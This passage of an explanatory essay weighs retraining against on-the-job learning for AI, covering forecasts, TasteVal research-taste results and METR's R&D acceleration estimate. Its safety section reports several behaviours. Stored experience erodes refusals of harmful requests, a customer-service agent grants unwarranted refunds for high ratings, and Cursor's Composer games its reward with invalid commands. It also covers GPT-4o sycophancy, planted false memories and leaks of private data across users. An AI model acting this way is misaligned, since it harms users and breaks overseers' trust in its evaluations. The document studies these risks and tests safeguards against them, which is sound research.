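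Retraining has the advantage when there are many separate discoveries. A new model can absorb the work of thousands of agents at once and doesn't have to reread their notes before starting. The agent in the earlier example spent an hour and a half rereading each discovery, and its progress stopped at the fourth. If training put those four discoveries into the weights in a usable form, the agent could start on the fifth immediately.

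Successive training runs and notes can work together, with the notes covering the months between releases. The argument in *Prosaic Continual Learning* depends on this. Even in its worst case, the space for memories lasts 50 days, which is not far short of the two to three months between releases in 2026.

### What doesn't get through

Retraining passes on general lessons much better than local facts. Monday's crash might contribute to a generally useful habit of checking free memory before raising the batch size. But the batch size that crashed one company's machine is useless to almost everyone else, so the developer has no reason to include it in the training data. Even if it were included, a single mention would probably not be enough for the model to use it reliably. The developer may never receive private records, and removing identifying details from the ones it does receive can also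 remove what made them useful.

Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that they could easily train a model for that. Patel argues that a person learns the task without anyone building a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and that every job involves many such tasks.

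Suppose a custom training process costs $10,000 to build and saves two hours of work a week at $60 an hour. It would pay for itself in about 19 months, and by then the developer would have replaced the underlying model several times. A LoRA adapter trained for the old weights wouldn't fit the new ones, so the laboratory would have to retrain it. Notes and code survive an upgrade more easily. For example, the harness code that Liu and colleagues evolved with Qwen also helped DeepSeek.

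Millidge has suggested that agents could learn on the job and add what they learned to a shared model. Patel expects diminishing returns from this, because the millionth AI consultant is unlikely to see much that the others missed. That seems right for general consulting skills, but each client would still have its own accounts, habits and unwritten rules. A shared model could hold those details only if the clients allowed it, and it would have to keep each client's details separate from the others'.

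### Is the lack of learning on the job a bottleneck?

Patel (2025) argued in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. He said that models don't improve this way, and that written summaries of a session lose much of what the models learned in it. Claude Code would often undo an improvement it had worked out with him because the summary left out the reason for it. He also saw no obvious way to add continuous learning to language models.

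He therefore concluded that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed that the problem was a major bottleneck, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer.

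In December 2025 Patel added an argument based on what developers do. If models will soon learn on the job, he wrote, there is no point in training them on Excel in advance, and if they won't, human-level AI isn't close. This choice is too stark because, as he acknowledges, teaching common tools once for everybody is efficient, and a developer can do that while also working on models that learn on the job. He expected developers to release early versions of continual learning in 2026, and human-level learning to take another five to ten years.

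Some people at Anthropic think continual learning is close to being solved. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that it "is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The methods published since then don't support this optimism. In Wang and colleagues' test, even the best model, after learning a hundred passages in sequence, answered fewer questions correctly than a model that had never trained on the passages. Anthropic may have better unpublished methods.

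Specialists also disagree about how much work remains. Karpathy thinks it will take "three or four or five" more big papers. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, is more doubtful because current methods still rely on people to prepare the data and plan which parts of the model to update. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" in a more recent Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. But he and Javed, his former student, argue that the world is far too complex for any agent to capture, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. On that view, periodic retraining can't replace learning during use, however good each new model is.

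Others think AI doesn't need to learn as people do. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argues that larger and better systems will eventually behave as if they learned like humans. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that models could transform society even if they stayed near their current level and never learned continually. Both arguments depend on whether general ability and good notes are enough for most valuable work.

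Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that models differ from people only in degree. They are worse at judging their own work and need more examples to learn from, but he says they are improving at both. He expects AI to automate AI research before it can learn from as few examples as the best humans. One of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, gave a 50% chance that AI will learn on the job as humans do by the end of 2028, because automated research would speed up the search for a method. Patel finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could solve the problem.

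Much therefore depends on how well frozen models can do research.

### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models choose experiments on eight machine-learning problems, such as selecting training text or fine-tuning a model. Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed agent running Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard for comparison.

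The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, its multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts, which includes the experts' pay.

The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, 2025, and every 3.0 months after that. At the newer rate, it grows tenfold in ten months. But final scores doubled only every 14.6 months throughout the period, with no sign of acceleration, which is a 1.6-fold increase in ten months. The two measures can diverge because the multiplier gives no extra credit for exceeding the expert's final score. Across newer models, the speed of reaching expert-level results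 improved far more than the final results did.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas. None of 540 solutions that the models submitted contained a component missing from the published literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the best runs. None of the experts' solutions contained one either. Most of the experts' solutions combined known techniques, as did most solutions from the better models. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time and computing power for invention, so the test can't settle Byrnes's doubts about whether frozen models can build new fields.

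The problems were also easier to score than most research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four problems are too few to rule out chance. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was noise, while the best experts allowed for noise from the start.

Choosing which problem to work on is a separate skill. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50% and the estimated agreement among people was 77%. This result is a reason not to extend TasteVal's trend to all research, although agreement with researchers doesn't prove good judgement.

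### A better model or a more experienced one

TasteVal's trend measures progress from one model to the next. Each model made six separate attempts at each problem. Within an attempt, the model learned from its experiments through its context, but the test didn't measure whether experience from one attempt could help with another.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* allows a rough comparison between upgrading a model and letting it keep its experience. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 70 and Claude Opus 5 scored about 80. Sonnet gained 7.6 points when it kept its session from task to task, so switching to the newer model helped slightly more than experience did, although Opus is also a more expensive line. Sonnet gained more from experience than any other agent in the study, so for most of them the comparison would favour upgrading even more.

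New models can also complete longer tasks in a single session. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours. The earlier example of five discoveries, at three hours each, would fit into one such session without any notes. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, after seven more doublings, or 28 months, models could complete a chain of discoveries that takes a person a working year of 2,000 hours. But the context window has hardly grown since mid-2025, so a session that long would still rely on summaries or notes.

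### Is the loop speeding up?

AI already seems to be speeding up the development of its successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of interviews and access to internal data. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Faster growth in training compute doesn't account for the acceleration.

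The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Progress can also accelerate for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began to increase almost twice as fast in April 2024. Claude still wrote very little of Anthropic's code at that time. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of models trained to reason at length.

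Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If only methods are improving faster, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. In her simple model, the rate at which researchers find better methods depends equally on labour and on computing for experiments:

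rate ∝ √(labour × computing)

With the same computing power, increasing the rate two- to threefold requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report an effect of about twelve times.

Better choices of experiment would reduce the labour required. If they doubled what each hour of computing achieved, tripling the rate would require 4.5 times the labour instead of nine. TasteVal's multiplier therefore matters for forecasts of AI progress.

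The results at Anthropic weaken the claim that AI must learn on the job before it can greatly speed up AI research, but they don't show that the loop would work without people. According to a summary of METR's assessment on the website Globaia, the acceleration comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. The researchers do learn on the job. They remember why an earlier run failed and which promising result disappeared at a larger scale, and can supply this knowledge when an agent needs it.

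The loop could eventually produce a way for models to learn while they are being used. According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist thinks breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. If one of those breakthroughs is a reliable way to update weights during use, frozen models will have helped remove this limit for later models.

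## What can go wrong when a system keeps what it learns?

A model that updated its weights during use would lose a safety advantage of frozen models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as training, freezing, evaluation and release. Because the weights are already frozen, a safety institute tests the same ones that people will use, and its results stay valid until the next version.

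Frozen weights also make faults easier to reproduce. An engineer with the same weights and a complete log of the context can recompute the probabilities behind a harmful reply, then sample again to find out how often it occurs.

In the notation of the update rule, the institute tests (θ₀, s₀). After n updates, users of a frozen model with notes get (θ₀, sₙ), so the test no longer covers the whole system, even though the weights are the same. The engineer can still reproduce a fault, because the log of the context includes any notes the harness loaded. If the weights change too, users get (θₙ, sₙ), and somebody has to keep every version of the weights so that faults can be reproduced. For a model with 70 billion weights, a year of nightly versions would take about 51 TB, or 146 GB if each update is a small adapter.

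### Unsafe behaviour from harmless work

Notes alone can greatly change a tested model's behavior. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. In one experiment, a coding agent with a frozen model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, fixed software bugs for three rounds and wrote down the strategies that worked. Once those strategies were in its context, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

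*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had collected experience only from harmless tasks by giving them harmful requests to carry out in a web browser. Across five models, the experience raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded by 5 to 16 percentage points. Extra instructions of the same length, with no experience in them, raised it by 0 to 3 points, so longer context alone did not explain the increase. The stored experience showed how to complete tasks but included no examples of when to stop.

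Some of the increase in unsafe cases reflects greater ability rather than less caution. Zhao and colleagues examined cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and found that memory had sometimes only corrected formatting errors in the agent's output that had previously blocked the task. These corrections explained at most 17% of the browser cases for any model, but 18% to 39% of the cases in a simulated household. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be more robust.

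An agent can also learn a shortcut that pleases users but harms its owner. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

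Training produced a more gradual decline in safety. In Absolute Zero, a model writes its own coding problems and trains on solving them. Shao and colleagues found that the model's replies to harmful requests became steadily less safe over 200 training steps, although the coding problems contained nothing explicitly harmful.

Changes to the harness can have a similar effect. An automated search for a better coding workflow produced one that writes three answers and combines them. This workflow cut refusals of harmful requests from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step could favour a detailed harmful answer over a harmless sketch.

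*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) studied what happens when breaking rules earns agents more reward, which it did not in the earlier experiments. Agents that started out well-behaved moved towards the more rewarding behaviour, and in groups they also copied it from one another. Existing training methods gave only limited protection against this.

### Deleting a bad skill

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that harmful information in a document is easy to remove, because someone can delete the document. By contrast, nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. But deleting a document may not be enough if the agent has already used it to write others.

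Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Self-Evolution Backfires* with an agent that completes tasks by typing shell commands. In each of five rounds, the agent attempted 50 tasks three times each. After every round, a model turned the attempts into written skills, with the existing skills in its context. One version of the agent kept every new skill, while the other tested skills before using them. With only three human-written skills, the agent solved 46% of the tasks.

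| Round | Skills when keeping everything | Tasks solved (%) | Skills when testing first | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48 | 5 | 52 |
| 2 | 68 | 60 | 15 | 58 |
| 3 | 105 | 62 | 25 | 62 |
| 4 | 141 | 52 | 30 | 68 |
| 5 | 179 | 50 | 37 | 72 |

The researchers then tried to repair the library of 179 skills. Removing eight harmful skills raised the score from 50.0% to 51.7%. Also removing the skills descended from them raised it to 56.7%, still below the peak of 62.3%. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in the version-control program Git had led to two more, on merging and rebasing. After the researchers deleted the original, the other two remained, and the agent kept failing four of seven Git tasks.

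The Git example is better evidence than the overall scores, because a gain of 1.7 points is less than one task out of 50 and the confidence intervals for each round are about 30 points wide. Removing descendants also makes the library smaller, which may help by itself. *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a library keeps growing without retiring unhelpful skills, the right skill becomes harder to find and irrelevant ones enter the context.

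Shang and colleagues call the damage irreversible, but they tested only removing skills from the final library. Restoring a saved copy from round three would bring back the library that scored 62%, though the agent would lose everything it had learned since.

Recording which skills were in the context when the agent wrote a new one would help with repairs, but it could mark far too many skills as suspect. If the model saw the whole library each time, all 144 skills from rounds two to five would count as descendants of every skill from round one. It would be more useful to record which earlier skills the new one relied on.

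### Undoing a bad update to the weights

Restoring an earlier version also works for weights. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began withdrawing the update three days later. Because OpenAI still had the previous version, it could do this without finding the fault in the weights.

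Noticing the fault was harder. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the fault to relying too much on short-term feedback from users. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but that the company released it because users in trials reacted favourably.

Frequent updates leave less time for testing. Cursor now trains its Composer model, which writes and edits code, on users' reactions, much as it did with Tab. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company releases new weights as often as every five hours, after automated tests for serious regressions. At that pace, by the time a two-week safety evaluation finished, the version it tested would be 67 releases old.

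Composer also learned ways to avoid bad scores. The training system originally discarded attempts with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue an invalid command on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking users questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed the fall in edits through monitoring and changed the reward.

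A bad update is harder to undo when a model stores what it learns on the job in its weights. Suppose a model updates every night and someone discovers in June that a March update made it less cautious. Restoring the February weights would also erase three months of useful lessons. The developer could retrain on the saved records without the bad ones, but would first have to identify them. Catastrophic forgetting is another risk, because new learning can overwrite safety training stored in the same weights.

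### One memory for many users

A lesson that is correct for one user can be wrong for another. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital-database agent that stores one user's remark that "last year" means the past twelve months. When another user asks about last year, meaning the calendar year, the agent returns a wrong count without warning. The researchers wrote harmless conventions like this one and paired them with related tasks that GPT-4o could do correctly without them. The conventions affected 57% to 71% of the results. Everyday use would probably produce fewer errors, since the researchers chose tasks on which the conventions could matter.

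An agent may also store a false claim. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that record a user's claim and later treat it as trusted information. Other people may deliberately plant false memories. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that such content can spread between agents through messages and shared stores.

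Shared memory can also reveal private information. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that most models train on conversations with one user at a time, so they don't learn to track who is allowed to know what. It cites a study in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of meeting-summary tasks, despite explicit privacy instructions.

In *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents with several users, adding private and shared memory raised the completeness of the agents' work by 14 to 25 percentage points. But the rate at which information reached people who shouldn't see it also rose, from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on how strong the privacy instructions were.

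The survey describes tests with synthetic users in which separate stores, or checks on who owned each entry, could block one route for such leaks. But complete separation would also prevent users from benefiting from one another's discoveries. *Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) presents MIXUA, a system designed to keep that benefit. It first separates the private parts of each work record from the reusable parts. One model uses the private parts to write notes that only that user's agents can read. Another model, which never sees the private parts, writes notes that other users may share.

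In tests with five synthetic users and seven agents, the success rate rose by 4.3 points when each user-agent pair had its own private memory, by 11.5 with a single shared memory, and by 16.3 with the best version of MIXUA. The researchers had planted private facts in the agents' working files. In the worst version of MIXUA, 4 of about 18,000 checks found one of these facts in memory that the wrong user or agent could read. Preferences about documents, such as date formats, leaked more often, in 0.9% to 4.8% of checks. MIXUA also can't represent a secret that belongs to a team, because it assigns each private fact to one user.

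Access checks of this kind require separate entries with known owners. If a developer trains one set of weights on everyone's work, the facts in those weights aren't labeled by owner, so the developer has to remove private information before training.

### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

Some of the best evidence supports testing skills before storing them. In Shang and colleagues' system, a new skill must be in the right format and not lower the agent's score on 14 separate tasks. A model then reviews it for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. The system adds the remaining skills one at a time and keeps each only if the whole set performs better. Removing the test on separate tasks lowered the final score from 72% to 62%, and removing the final selection instead lowered it to 64%.

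The advantage was much smaller on 200 short tasks from another benchmark, where the tested library scored 69.0%, the untested one 65.5% and the three original skills 57.5%. These trials also measure usefulness rather than safety. The strategies that made Shao and colleagues' coding agent less cautious might well have passed them, because those strategies came from successful work on bugs.

Other safeguards try to limit how far an agent changes. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that adapting to new tasks can erode an agent's earlier abilities, whether it changes its weights, memory, skills or workflow. They propose a method to preserve those abilities. *SAHOO* (2026) measures changes in the meaning, wording and structure of a system's output as it improves itself, and combines these measurements with rules the system must keep following.

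| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Telling the agent to treat memories only as references | Shao and colleagues: refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, compared with 99.4% before the agent had memories |
| Storing examples of refusals | Zhao and colleagues: fewer harmful requests succeeded, but so did fewer harmless tasks |
| More safety training after self-training | Shao and colleagues: safe replies rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level |
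| Removing one user's conventions before storing a record | Yang and colleagues: affected results fell from 57% to 6% in a chat workspace, and from 71% to 33% in one medical database |
| Measuring drift and enforcing fixed rules | *SAHOO*: tested on three kinds of task, but not against deliberate attempts to evade the measure |
| Restoring earlier weights | OpenAI: used in practice with GPT-4o |
| Recording where each memory came from | Wang and colleagues: built into the system, but not tested as a way to inspect or delete memories |
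| Logs of every weight update, limits on drift and continuous certification | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative: proposals that still need development |

Repeated evaluation is the most direct way to find out whether a changed system is still safe, but rare faults take many tests to detect. If an update makes an agent comply with one harmful request in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. An agent that did ten tasks a day and updated its notes after each one would need 30,000 test requests a day. Every user's agent would need its own tests, since each would have different notes. The evaluator should also test a copy and then discard it, so that the agent doesn't learn from the test.

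A limit on drift could reduce this work by requiring a full evaluation only when the system differs enough from the version that passed. The limit is hard to choose because a small change in the notes can cause a large change in behaviour. A single well-rated refund apparently changed how Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent treated later requests.
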